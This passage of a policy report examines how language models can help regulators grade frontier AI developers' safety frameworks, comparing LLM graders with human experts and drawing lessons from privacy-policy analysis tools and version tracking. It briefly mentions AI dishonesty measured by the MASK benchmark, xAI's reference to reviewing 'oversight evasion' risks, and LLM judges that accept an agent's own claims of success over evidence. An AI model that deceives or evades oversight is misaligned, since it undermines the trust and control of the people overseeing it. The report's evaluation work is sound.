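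The first step matters for xAI because the form belongs to the Code's Transparency chapter, which xAI did not sign. The AI Office would therefore check xAI against the annex itself.

The disclosure is specific about where the data came from. It lists public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and data that xAI generated. Its only information about curation is that xAI "cleans, processes or modifies datasets", which is probably true of every developer. It contains nothing about bias, so the reviewer should ask xAI why.

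The amount of data is harder to grade. "Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" is a rough figure, but the range is very wide and covers every Grok model, while the annex calls for information about one model at a time. "Mentioned" is probably the right grade, and the reviewer could ask for a separate figure for each model.

### Why presence is easier to judge than adequacy

One passage is enough to show that a document includes a practice, and anyone can look up that passage. Whether the practice is adequate depends on facts outside the document, such as what the model can do, who might misuse it and what protections are feasible.

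For example, xAI's December framework requires a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before xAI deploys it. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. This threshold is clear and measurable, so any checker should grade it "specific". But a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would pass. To judge whether that is acceptable, a reviewer has to know how hard the test is and how other models score on it.

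The framework sets a stricter limit for chemistry and biology, where the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. But every answer counts equally toward that limit, even though one complete answer about a dangerous pathogen could matter more than a dozen harmless ones.

How much the reviewer needs to assess also depends on the law. SB 53 requires only an explanation, so a specific answer should generally satisfy it, even if the practice is weak. A bare mention is less likely to satisfy it, because it does not explain how the developer does anything. The AI Office can order a provider to mitigate a risk, so it has more use for the "adequate" grade. In either case, a language model can collect the threshold, the company's reasons for it and the equivalent thresholds in other frameworks. An expert should then make the decision and sign the reasons for it.

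Human experts who grade frameworks look for a great deal between a mention and an adequate practice. Risk-management researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked, for instance, for:

- the maximum harm the company will tolerate in each area, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage
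- a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet
- mitigations chosen before a model reaches a threshold, with evidence that they work
- firm wording, with less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will"

Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers deliberately set the standard well above current practice, so these scores don't mean that the companies are breaking the law.

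Even this exercise did not measure adequacy. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. The exercise also took a lot of work. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions about little more than 100 pages of frameworks. A language model could draft that much explanation in an afternoon, but a person would still have to read it.

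### Why omissions are hard to find

When the model marks a required item as absent, the official has no quotation to check, and the model may have overlooked a passage. The official should therefore treat every such finding as provisional.

It helps to run a second pass in which the reviewer gives the model one section of the document at a time and asks for the passage that comes closest to meeting the requirement, even if it falls short. A framework with twelve sections produces at most twelve near misses, which a person can read in a few minutes. In xAI's June framework, this pass should find the SOC 2 evaluations, which the official can then reject with a reason.

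An agency can also test how well its own system detects missing text. Staff take a framework they know well, delete the passages that answer one question, and run the check again. Repeating this fifty times with different passages estimates what share of omissions the system catches (its recall), and including some unaltered copies shows how often it raises false alarms. The test may overstate recall, because a deleted passage can leave traces, such as an entry in the table of contents, that wouldn't exist if the company had never written about the subject.

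Sometimes the missing material is in another document. xAI's June framework doesn't mention the California law and takes much of its terminology from the EU's Code. The December framework cites "independent third-party assessments" of the models' hacking abilities and has one sentence on internal use, which says xAI reviews risks "like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". The answer on third parties is "absent" only if the June document replaced the December one as xAI's framework for California. An official can settle this by asking xAI which one it relies on.

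OpenAI and Anthropic also divide their material between documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the California and EU rules. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing severe risks and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 and presented as its answer to SB 53.

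A reviewer who uploads only one document from such a pair may report omissions that don't exist. If the reviewer uploads both, the model can miss a real omission by finding the answer outside the framework, when SB 53 requires the framework itself to describe all ten matters. The reviewer should therefore record which document contains each answer and, if it isn't the framework, whether the framework refers to it, so that lawyers can decide whether a reference is enough.

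Redaction causes a different problem, because a required passage may exist where the reader can't see it. SB 53 requires developers to attach notes to their redactions, which helps a little. If a developer notes in the security section that it has removed details of its access controls, the reviewer should record the passage as "redacted" and quote the note. If a passage is blacked out without a note, the reviewer should record that separately, because leaving out the note may itself break the law.

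### Standard templates and machine-readable filings

Much of this work would be unnecessary if companies filed their answers in a fixed format. The finding that *OmniCompliance-100K* mistook for a duty calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53's section on frameworks and transparency reports doesn't set a format for either.

Some companies already use headings that are close to the legal requirements. The headings in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include critical safety incidents, security risk management, input from external experts and framework changes, which all correspond to items on California's list. A framework text hosted by METR (2025) has separate headings for independent external evaluators and internal-use risk reports. Headings like these make the relevant text easier for both people and models to find, but an item with only vague text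 under its heading still counts only as "mentioned".

A simple improvement would be a one-page index filed with each framework. Each row would give the document, version and page that answer one question. A company could also mark a row "redacted" or "not applicable" and give a reason. If a program could read each field without interpreting prose, the regulator could find the blanks without using a language model.

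Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) did something similar for AI test results in *Evaluation Cards*. They gathered about 102,000 results on 5,816 models into one structured record. Each item had its own field, so software could count the missing items without anyone reading thousands of reports. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test. The documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete.

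Reuel and colleagues point out that similar forms and checklists never became widely used, partly because they made people enter the same information again. Their system fills in most fields from existing sources. A regulator could similarly have a language model draft the index from the published framework, then ask the developer to correct and sign it. The developer knows where everything is, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements would arguably cover what it signs.

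An index would not show whether the answers are good. A company could cite a sentence such as "we engage external experts where appropriate" in the row on third-party assessment, and the program would count the row as complete.

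## How accurately models judge documents against requirements

Before an agency lets a language model grade filings, it needs to know how often the model's grades match an expert's. Researchers have measured this on fictional documentation and on real model cards. None of the tests described here used a Model Report or a framework published under SB 53, so their results are only a rough guide to accuracy on those documents.

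### A test with fictional documents

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a regulator's work. The researchers gave ten models 120 excerpts of technical documentation for "high-risk" AI systems, a category in the AI Act that includes credit scoring and exam monitoring. Companies rarely publish such documentation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write it. The model first invented a system, then planned whether and how it would breach one article of the Act, and finally wrote an excerpt that a company might submit.

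Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts. Each excerpt had three raters, who scored its probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. One credit-scoring excerpt, for example, received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict rater and one unusually generous one, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them.

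The models read the same excerpts and articles, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as experts | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
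| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

This version of kappa counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement, so a model can get a high kappa even if it is often one point off. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' score exactly on only 72 of the 120 excerpts, but it was within one point on 113.

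Gemini's 0.863 and the lawyers' alpha of 0.651 are different statistics, and the median of three people's scores is steadier than any one person's. The two figures therefore don't establish that Gemini outperformed the lawyers.

The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o score less generously. In their standard prompt, they asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair", and GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.46 points above the experts'. When they asked for "harsh but fair" scores instead, the gap fell to 0.13 points, but weighted kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. GPT-4o also became worse at ranking the excerpts from least to most compliant. Marking everything down equally would have left the ranking about the same, so it must have marked down some of the wrong excerpts. Leaving out the text of the law lowered kappa more, to 0.654.

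There are several reasons to expect lower accuracy on frontier developers' filings:

- GPT-4.1 mini wrote each non-compliant excerpt around a planned breach. A real company has an incentive to leave its weaknesses out.
- Each excerpt concerned one article. A system card is much longer and can cover dozens of requirements.
- The excerpts ranged from clearly compliant to clearly non-compliant. If most real filings fall in the middle, errors of the same size will produce a lower kappa.
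- The high-risk articles set standards for the system itself, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe what it does. A model could be good at applying one kind of rule and poor at the other.

Marino and colleagues leave the Act's rules on general-purpose models to future work.

Models did worse in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), in which they and human raters scored how closely pairs of real AI safety policy documents matched on topics such as safety testing. The models' scores differed from the human scores by an average of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.45 points for GPT-5 in AIReg-Bench. The human raters mostly agreed with each other, so the task was probably clear enough. The paper suggests that the models lacked a detailed scoring guide and worked examples, which an agency could supply.

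### Leniency

Half of the models in AIReg-Bench gave higher scores than the experts more often than lower ones. Other studies have found a similar tendency in different kinds of work. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models rated one another's assessments of the risks posed by merchants, and their scores averaged 0.46 points above those of 26 payment-industry experts. GPT-5.1 was the exception, with scores almost identical to the experts'.

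*OSReward* (2026) suggests one cause. It tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted failed attempts about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, and even the strongest judges did so about twice as often. They relied much more on the agent's own account of what it had done than on the screenshots. A safety framework is also a company's own account of what it does, and the reviewer usually has no independent evidence to check it against.

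For a regulator, a lenient model is usually worse than a strict one, because an official will check a requirement wrongly marked as missing and find the passage, but may never check a vague sentence that the model wrongly accepted. The direction of a model's errors therefore matters as well as its agreement score. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar kappas, but Grok 4 was too lenient about three times as often.

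### Searching for disclosures

Before a document can be graded, someone has to find the relevant passages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of people and models at this task. It scores 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used to train its model.

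Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The team researched the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) by hand and ran an AI agent on the same task. The agent used Claude 4 and could open PDFs and make up to ten searches per indicator on the company's own sites.

For each company, the agent on average missed information that the people had found on 8 indicators and found extra information on 13. The two did about equally well on the other 79, which presumably include indicators where neither found anything.

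The agent did much better on some subjects than others. On usage policies and what happens after release, it added information on almost nine indicators per company and missed information on fewer than three. On training data and computing power, it added information on one indicator for every two companies and missed information on nearly three per company. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about training tend to be deep inside a few long documents, while facts about usage are scattered over many web pages. Safety frameworks and system cards are long documents, so an agency should not expect the agent's better results to carry over to them.

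The agent also produced false positives, passages that look relevant but don't answer the question, much as xAI's security audits could be mistaken for outside risk assessment. The agent's answers were much longer than the team's, which left more room for irrelevant material. Telling false positives from relevant passages often took deep expertise, so the team reviewed every item by hand, and the agent didn't set any of the published scores. The comparison doesn't count the false positives, so it can't show the agent's precision or how much time the agent would save.

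Before publishing, the team sent each company its draft scores. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. A regulator could likewise send each company a draft list of omissions and invite a response.

### Grading real model documentation

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) tested a model's grades on real documents. It examined what the developers of 26 code-writing models disclose about 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, wages and energy use. The grader was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that an agency could run on its own server.

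Instead of asking for an overall grade, the researchers had Gemma answer five yes-or-no questions, each stricter than the last. Applied to outside risk assessment, they would be roughly:

1. Does the document mention outside assessors at all?
2. Does it go beyond stating that the company uses them?
3. Does it specify who they are or what they assess?
4. Could an outsider identify them?
5. Does it give something checkable, such as a link to their report?

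The score is the number of yes answers before the first no. Gemma had to supply a quotation for every yes, and a program confirmed that all 2,589 quotations appeared in the text. Further automatic checks, such as one for quotations taken from a bibliography entry, changed only 6 of 1,447 scores.

Two of the researchers then graded 80 items independently, without seeing Gemma's answers. Their weighted kappa was 0.87 with each other and 0.80 with Gemma. They gave the same score as each other 79% of the time and the same score as Gemma 69% of the time. The difference in kappa was not statistically significant, but the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 in Gemma's favor to 0.19 against it, so the test doesn't show that Gemma is as good as a person.

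Gemma gave the same scores when the researchers ran it again, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Gemma may also be lenient, because Gemma 4 31B gave higher average scores than four other judges on every measure in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026). An agreement score alone would not show whether it was also too generous in ES-Trace.

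Scores depended heavily on which documents Gemma read. The average was 1.77 out of 5 when it read only the model cards, and 2.82 when it also read the documents they referred to. One OLMo 2 model scored 0 on emissions based on its card and 5 based on its technical report. However, some of the linked documents described a different model or version, so a reviewer who follows links also has to check which model and version each document describes.

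### Majority votes

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automated the whole process for less than $3. Its software searched the web for documentation on 50 models. Three language models then labelled each item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label was used.

The paper reports no comparison with human raters. It calls the software validated because it ran on many kinds of models, but this shows only that the software handles different formats, not that its labels are right. The number of items is also unclear, because the text gives 23 and the scoring table lists 36.

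Majority voting among models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority answer will be correct about 90% of the time, but if all three make the same mistakes, it will be correct only 80% of the time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) likewise notes that combining model judges reduces random variation but leaves the biases they share.

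Models sometimes disagree sharply, though. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two experts and three models rated 100 AI-written model and dataset cards before and after editing. When one of the two editing models made the edits, both experts rated the cards at least 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale. Two of the rating models also scored the edited cards clearly higher, but the third, GPT-OSS, scored them almost the same as the originals (3.02 against 2.95). A vote among the models would hide a disagreement like this. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes sending such cases to a person instead, which seems a better way for a regulator to use three models.

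### How xAI scored both 80% and 14%

xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas, among the best companies, but 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, where it tied for last. Both projects measured transparency and appeared in the same month.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the Atlas and the Index ask about. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, which are the main subjects of xAI's model card for Grok 4.1. Training data gets 15%, and hardware, software and energy together get 5%. A company that disclosed nothing on these topics could still score 80%. The Index has 20 indicators on training data and nine on computing. xAI scored zero on how it acquired its data and on the data's properties, and met one of the nine computing indicators.

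The projects also differ in what they count as disclosure. The Atlas has a middle grade for vague information, while the Index gives a point only if the company meets the full criterion. For example, xAI's later training-data disclosure names only broad types of source, which would earn at least "mentioned" in the Atlas. It would probably earn no point in the Index, which asks for the five largest sources of each kind. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that the team made several indicators stricter that year.

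The evidence also differed. The Index scored Grok 3 from xAI's own publications, while the Atlas searched the wider web and doesn't list the models it scored. People did the scoring for the Index, and language models did it for the Atlas. With so many differences, nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the gap is due to the language models' scoring errors.

A third checklist, *MÖVE* (2026), is a benchmark for the German public sector that scored 39 models on 21 questions about the AI Act's documentation requirements. The average score was 64%, compared with 41% in the Index.

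A regulator has less freedom than these researchers to choose its questions, because the law sets them. But it still has to decide how much detail is enough, and it should write that down before grading any developer. It should also avoid total scores. Under SB 53, a large developer that leaves out one of the ten required matters has broken the law however well it covers the other nine, and a score of 90% would obscure that.

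### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all ten models in AIReg-Bench. No rerun on their 2026 successors seems to have appeared, nor has a 2026 edition of the Index.

The new tests mostly cover skills related to judging documents against requirements, rather than that task itself. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests whether software can classify a system's risk level under the EU AI Act, find the relevant articles and answer questions about the law. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a contest in answering such questions. A model could answer all of these questions correctly and still accept a vague paragraph in a filing as meeting a requirement.

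EQS Group's *EQS AI Benchmark Volume 2* tested newer models on the same 120 corporate compliance tasks as its October 2025 benchmark, though these did not cover AI filings. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 87.6%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 within two points. EQS sells compliance software and announced the results in a press release, so its results are weak evidence for a regulator.

Newer models would probably do better on AIReg-Bench too, but the benchmark may not show by how much. Once a model is about as close to the median as another lawyer would be, further gains are hard to distinguish from disagreement among the experts.

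An agency will therefore need its own test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a good place to start because it has human experts' scores for twelve companies' real frameworks. But those scores are public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Staff could grade some newly revised frameworks themselves and keep the results private.

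The test should also include the same text under different names. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that some models changed their ratings when only the filename changed. If a framework gets a better grade with Anthropic's name on it than with xAI's, the agency should remove company names before grading.

### What a regulator could hand over

The evidence gives reasonable support for letting a model search long filings and linked pages, collect quotations and propose grades. The grades should come from specific questions like those in ES-Trace, because the models did much worse when they had no detailed guide. Officials would still have to read the quotations, as the Index team did.

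These results don't justify letting a model decide whether a company has complied with the law. Across the full ES-Trace sample, Gemma gave the same score as a person about 76% of the time. At that rate, about 72 of the 300 answers in a review of twelve frameworks would differ from an official's. Two officials who agreed as often as the ES-Trace researchers did would differ on about 63 answers, so a second person should also check any grade that could lead to a penalty.

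## What automated analysis of privacy policies found, and where it stopped

In a privacy policy, a company tells users what personal data it collects and who receives it. Many laws require these policies, and there are far too many policies for regulators to read. Researchers have been training software to analyze them since at least 2012, which probably makes this the longest-running attempt to check mandatory disclosures automatically. Some researchers also compared the policies with what the companies' products did.

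### From law students to language models

The early systems had to learn from labelled examples. In *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus*, Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016) had law students label 115 website policies, a collection known as OPP-115. Three students read each policy independently and marked every passage about a data practice, such as sharing data with other companies. Each student took an average of 72 minutes per policy, which came to more than 400 hours in total. They produced about 23,000 labels, some of them duplicates.

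How well the students agreed depended on the subject. Their kappa was 0.91 on "Do Not Track", a browser setting that policies mention by name, and 0.55 on how long companies keep data. Wilson and colleagues then trained software on 75 of the policies and tested it on the other 40. Their best program had an overall F1 score of 0.66 (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are). It scored 1.0 on Do Not Track and 0.12 on data retention. The students had labelled four times as many retention practices as Do Not Track ones, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference.

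*Polisis* (Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks that learned the vocabulary of privacy from 130,000 unlabelled policies. They were then trained on 65 policies from OPP-115 and tested on the remaining 50. Their average F1 score was 0.84, but that figure includes credit for correctly leaving a label off, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.66.

Polisis could also turn its labels into coloured privacy icons, which matched icons based on the students' labels 88.4% of the time. Harkous and colleagues compared its icons with those the software company Disconnect had assigned to 354 policies using data from TRUSTe, a privacy-certification company. Most of Disconnect's icons were yellow, meaning that users could opt out. Polisis gave far fewer yellow icons because its rule required an opt-out in every relevant passage. The two sets came close only when Harkous and colleagues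 accepted an opt-out anywhere in the policy, even one about something else. They suspected that TRUSTe had been lenient, though some policies may have changed between the two assessments.

The CLAUDETTE project tied this work more closely to legal requirements. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lists information that companies must give people about their data. Two months later, researchers working with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, published an assessment of 14 large companies' policies. None fully complied, according to Fortune (2018). Of 3,659 sentences, 401 contained unclear language (TechHQ's *Facebook and others feign compliance with GDPR*), and about a third of the clauses were potentially problematic or gave too little information (Digital Watch's *Automating the Evaluation of Privacy Policies using Artificial Intelligence*).

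BEUC (2018) explained that the researchers themselves had analysed the policies and used the results to train CLAUDETTE, although TechHQ credited the analysis to an AI engine. The figures therefore describe the policies and don't measure CLAUDETTE's accuracy.

General-purpose language models have since replaced all these systems. They can label a passage by following written instructions, an approach researchers were already trying in *PolicyGPT* (2023). *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) reports that by 2024 Rodriguez and colleagues had found that such models matched or beat the older software on standard tests. Researchers no longer need labelled examples to train a model for this task, but the examples are still useful for measuring its accuracy.

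### Contradictions within one policy

A policy can cover every required subject and still contradict itself. Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2019), in *PolicyLint*, built a program that looks for such contradictions in three steps:

1. It learns which terms include others from phrases such as "personal information, such as your email address".
2. It reduces each sentence about data to its parts: who collects or shares the data, whether they do or don't, what the data is, and who receives it.
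3. It looks for pairs of statements in which the company denies collecting something and elsewhere admits collecting it, or a specific kind of it.

The developer of a popular recipe app wrote in its privacy policy, "We do not collect personally identifiable information from our users." Elsewhere in the policy, it wrote that it might collect their email addresses, which it had defined as non-personal.

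PolicyLint flagged at least one pair of contradictory statements in 14.2% of 11,430 Android app policies. Andow and colleagues confirmed 510 contradictions by hand and managed to email 244 of the companies. Eleven replied, and three corrected their policies. Two of those three explained that the text was left over from an earlier version. Another company insisted that an email address is personal only if it contains something like the user's name.

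Many of PolicyLint's other warnings were probably wrong. *PoliGraph* (2022) checked 86 of the contradictions PolicyLint reported in PoliGraph's own test set and judged 79 to be false alarms. A policy doesn't contradict itself by saying that a company collects data to provide its service but not for advertising, or from adults but not from children. PoliGraph's improved program took account of purposes, children and the difference between sharing and selling, but only 53 of the 211 pairs it still flagged were real contradictions. The program had often missed a condition, for example that a promise covered visiting a site but not signing up for an account.

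Andow and colleagues had found far fewer false alarms, only 5 of 204 in one group. They had chosen groups that looked suspicious, such as policies in which the company denied collecting personal information but admitted collecting email addresses. A program's precision can therefore be much higher on hand-picked types of contradiction than overall.

Some of the disagreement is about what legally counts as selling data. *PoliGraph* treats "we share data" and "we do not sell data" as compatible. Brackin holds that a company contradicts its promise not to sell data if it passes the data to advertising partners. California's Attorney General similarly treated such sharing as a sale under state law in a 2022 settlement with the retailer Sephora.

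Brackin's system uses language models to extract the statements and a panel of three models to vote on each suspicious pair. It found at least one contradiction in 12.2% of 123 policies collected in 2026, and in 36.5% of the OPP-115 policies from 2015. The two runs used different filters, so the gap doesn't show that policies have improved. A repeat run on the 2026 policies, with different models, found contradictions in 13.0% under the original rules and 20.3% after Brackin removed one filter. No human expert has checked the panel's verdicts, so its precision is unknown. Given PolicyLint's record, a regulator shouldn't rely on those percentages.

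A similar check on a safety framework would have to record the conditions attached to each commitment. Suppose a company promises not to deploy a model above some threshold without safeguards, but also describes its staff using such a model before the safeguards are ready. These statements contradict each other only if "deploy" includes internal use, and an official may have to ask the company whether it does.

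### Comparing policies with what apps do

Checking whether a privacy policy is true requires evidence beyond its text. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2020), Andow, Mahmud and colleagues described PoliCheck, which compares policies with network traffic. They used records from a modified version of Android that logged each app's access to sensitive data and intercepted what the app sent. PoliCheck identified which company owned each destination address, then looked for a matching statement in the policy.

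One of the apps was a Furby game with more than 10 million downloads. Its developer promised not to send the device ID to anyone, but the game sent the phone's unique hardware number to the software company Unity. A reviewer with only the text would probably have praised the promise for its clarity.

The study covered 13,796 apps and 45,603 data flows, each a type of data going to a particular recipient:

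| What the policy contained | Data flows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The exact data and recipient | 223 | 0.5% |
| Only broader terms | 25,578 | 56.1% |
| Nothing about the flow | 14,409 | 31.6% |
| A denial | 1,930 | 4.2% |
| Conflicting statements | 3,463 | 7.6% |

42.4% of the apps had at least one flow that the developer had left out of the policy or denied. The true share is probably lower, because in a manual check PoliCheck was correct on only 18 of the 25 flows it had marked as missing from the policy, compared with 139 of 153 flows overall. Its main error was to overlook disclosures spread over several sentences or sections. A language model checking a system card for omissions could make the same mistake.

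*MAPS* (Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, 2019) examined apps' code instead of their traffic, which made it possible to cover 1,035,853 free Android apps. It counted a "potential compliance issue" whenever an app's code accessed a type of data that its policy didn't disclose, and found an average of 2.89 per app. About half the apps had no link to a policy, which accounts for some of the issues. On a test set of 100 apps, the system's average F1 score for detecting issues was 0.71.

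Some apps' behavior also contradicted their developers' security claims. *On The Ridiculousness of Notice and Consent* (2019) identified 9,424 apps that sent personal identifiers without standard encryption. The developers of 28.4% of these apps claimed to protect data in transit.

A reviewer without access to code or traffic can still compare two documents from the same company. Brackin describes a 2023 project, ATLAS, that compared app developers' privacy policies with the privacy labels they supply to Apple. It found at least one possible discrepancy for 88% of the apps that had both. A mismatch shows that at least one of the documents needs correcting, but the comparison can't identify which one.

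### A million policies over two decades

For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), Amos, Acar and colleagues collected more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They built a tool that shows how each site's policy changed over more than twenty years. According to a summary in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), policies doubled in length over the period, and the GDPR had a large effect on their content.

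Longer policies weren't necessarily clearer. In a separate study cited in the same summary, Belcheva and colleagues found that the proportion of vague statements rose over time. If safety frameworks develop in the same way, later versions will take longer to check, and regulators may not learn much more from them.

The Amos collection depended on an archive that the companies didn't control. A regulator can build its own archive by saving every framework and system card on the day it appears.

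### Use by regulators

Zimmeck and colleagues tried their system with several regulators, including staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC pilot covered nine popular children's apps. The system identified 60 cases in which an app's code accessed personal data. A manual check confirmed 47, rejected 10 and left three unresolved. One developer's entire policy was a single line denying that it collected or disclosed personal information, although third-party code in its app accessed cookies and device identifiers.

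That did not prove a violation of the children's privacy law, because proof required evidence that the data left the phone. Zimmeck and colleagues suggested using their quick code check to choose apps for slower traffic tests, but they reported no enforcement action from the pilot. The PolicyLint and PoliCheck papers recommend their tools to regulators but report no cases either, so it is unclear whether any of this software has led to a fine or a court order.

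Companies can also use these tools. A European electronics manufacturer tried MAPS on several of its apps, including one whose original developers it could no longer reach, and the system seemed to speed up its compliance review. Frontier developers could likewise check their own filings for contradictions and leftover text before submitting them.

### What carries over to frontier AI

OPP-115 is a useful guide for an agency labelling safety frameworks to test its own model, because several people labelled each policy independently. For most answers, they had to mark the supporting words in the policy, and they could answer "unspecified" when it was vague.

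Vague wording was the main source of disagreement. Zimmeck and colleagues blamed it for the generally low agreement between people who label privacy policies. In OPP-115, even when the students had marked the same practice, about a third of the merged details had no majority answer. More legal training or a better model may not settle such cases, because the text doesn't contain the answer. The regulator can record the passage as vague and ask the company what it means.

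MAPS could make many mistakes about individual apps and still give a fair picture of a million of them. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, so every mistake concerns a named company, and there are too few frameworks to train a specialised classifier. The developers' documents are also longer and less alike than app policies, which often share templates. Andow and colleagues traced 59 contradictory policies to three templates.

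PoliCheck and MAPS depended on an independent record of what each app did, which anyone could obtain by downloading the app. Outsiders can't observe most of what a safety framework describes, such as how a company guards its model weights or uses unreleased models. Officials can therefore check only some of a developer's statements against outside evidence, such as release dates and independent test results.

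## Tracking what changed between versions of a safety framework

Earlier versions of a safety framework are outside evidence that is easy to collect. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. An official who reads only the current version cannot see which promises the company has weakened or dropped.

Most developers publish some explanation when they revise a framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of the change those explanations reveal. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, used Claude models to help trace individual commitments from one version to the next, and compared the results with each developer's own account. A regulator could copy the procedure, which has four stages:

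1. Save every version of the framework.
2. Pair each commitment in the old version with its successor in the new one.
3. Classify what happened to it.
4. Check whether the developer's account would tell a reader about the change.

### Saving every version

Zhu's archive holds 43 framework files, and for each one Zhu recorded the date, the source and a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash, so software can download a framework every day and alert staff when its hash changes, even if the web address and version number stay the same.

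Nine of the 43 were files that developers had swapped in for an earlier one without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial. Google DeepMind corrected a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some broken characters. But when Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025, it deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones, just those that exceed them. Someone who cites version 1.1 could mean either text.

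Companies also take old versions down. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework includes a changelog covering four versions, but the first three were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu looked. Anyone who hadn't saved them can't check the changelog against the earlier text.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office every update to their safety frameworks, so the office will accumulate an archive. SB 53 doesn't require this, so California's officials need to save copies themselves.

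### Why comparing the words is not enough

Ordinary software can mark every word that differs between two files, producing what lawyers call a redline. A regulator should always make one, because it takes almost no effort and catches every edit, but it doesn't separate material edits from editorial ones. Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 of its policy contains 15 edits. Zhu found that six were editorial, such as the new date, and that the other nine made five material changes. Four of those changes weakened a commitment, and the fifth added one.

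The redline was still more informative than the company's description. Anthropic described version 3.1 as two clarifications that didn't significantly change the policy's substance, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Neither that description nor the changelog inside the document properly explained two of the five changes, including one to how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports.

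Redlines are much less useful after a rewrite. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is structured so differently that its table of contents mentions the old AI Safety Levels only in an appendix. A redline against version 2.2 would mark nearly every sentence, including promises that Anthropic had only reworded. It would also show a passage as deleted if Anthropic had moved it to another document.

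### Matching and classifying commitments

Zhu counts any statement that binds the developer to a practice as a commitment, whether the verb is "must" or "may". Plain descriptions of what the company does, such as "we test every model", count as the strongest kind. Each commitment then gets one of six labels:

| Label | What happened |
|---|---|
| Retained | It requires the same thing, perhaps in new words or a new place |
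| Strengthened | It requires more |
| Weakened | It requires less |
| Removed | It has no successor |
| Relocated | It survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations |
| Added | It has no predecessor |

Every label except "retained" indicates a material change. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. "Will" is the most binding wording, followed by "aim to", "may" and "recommend". If a commitment becomes stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu labels it weakened.

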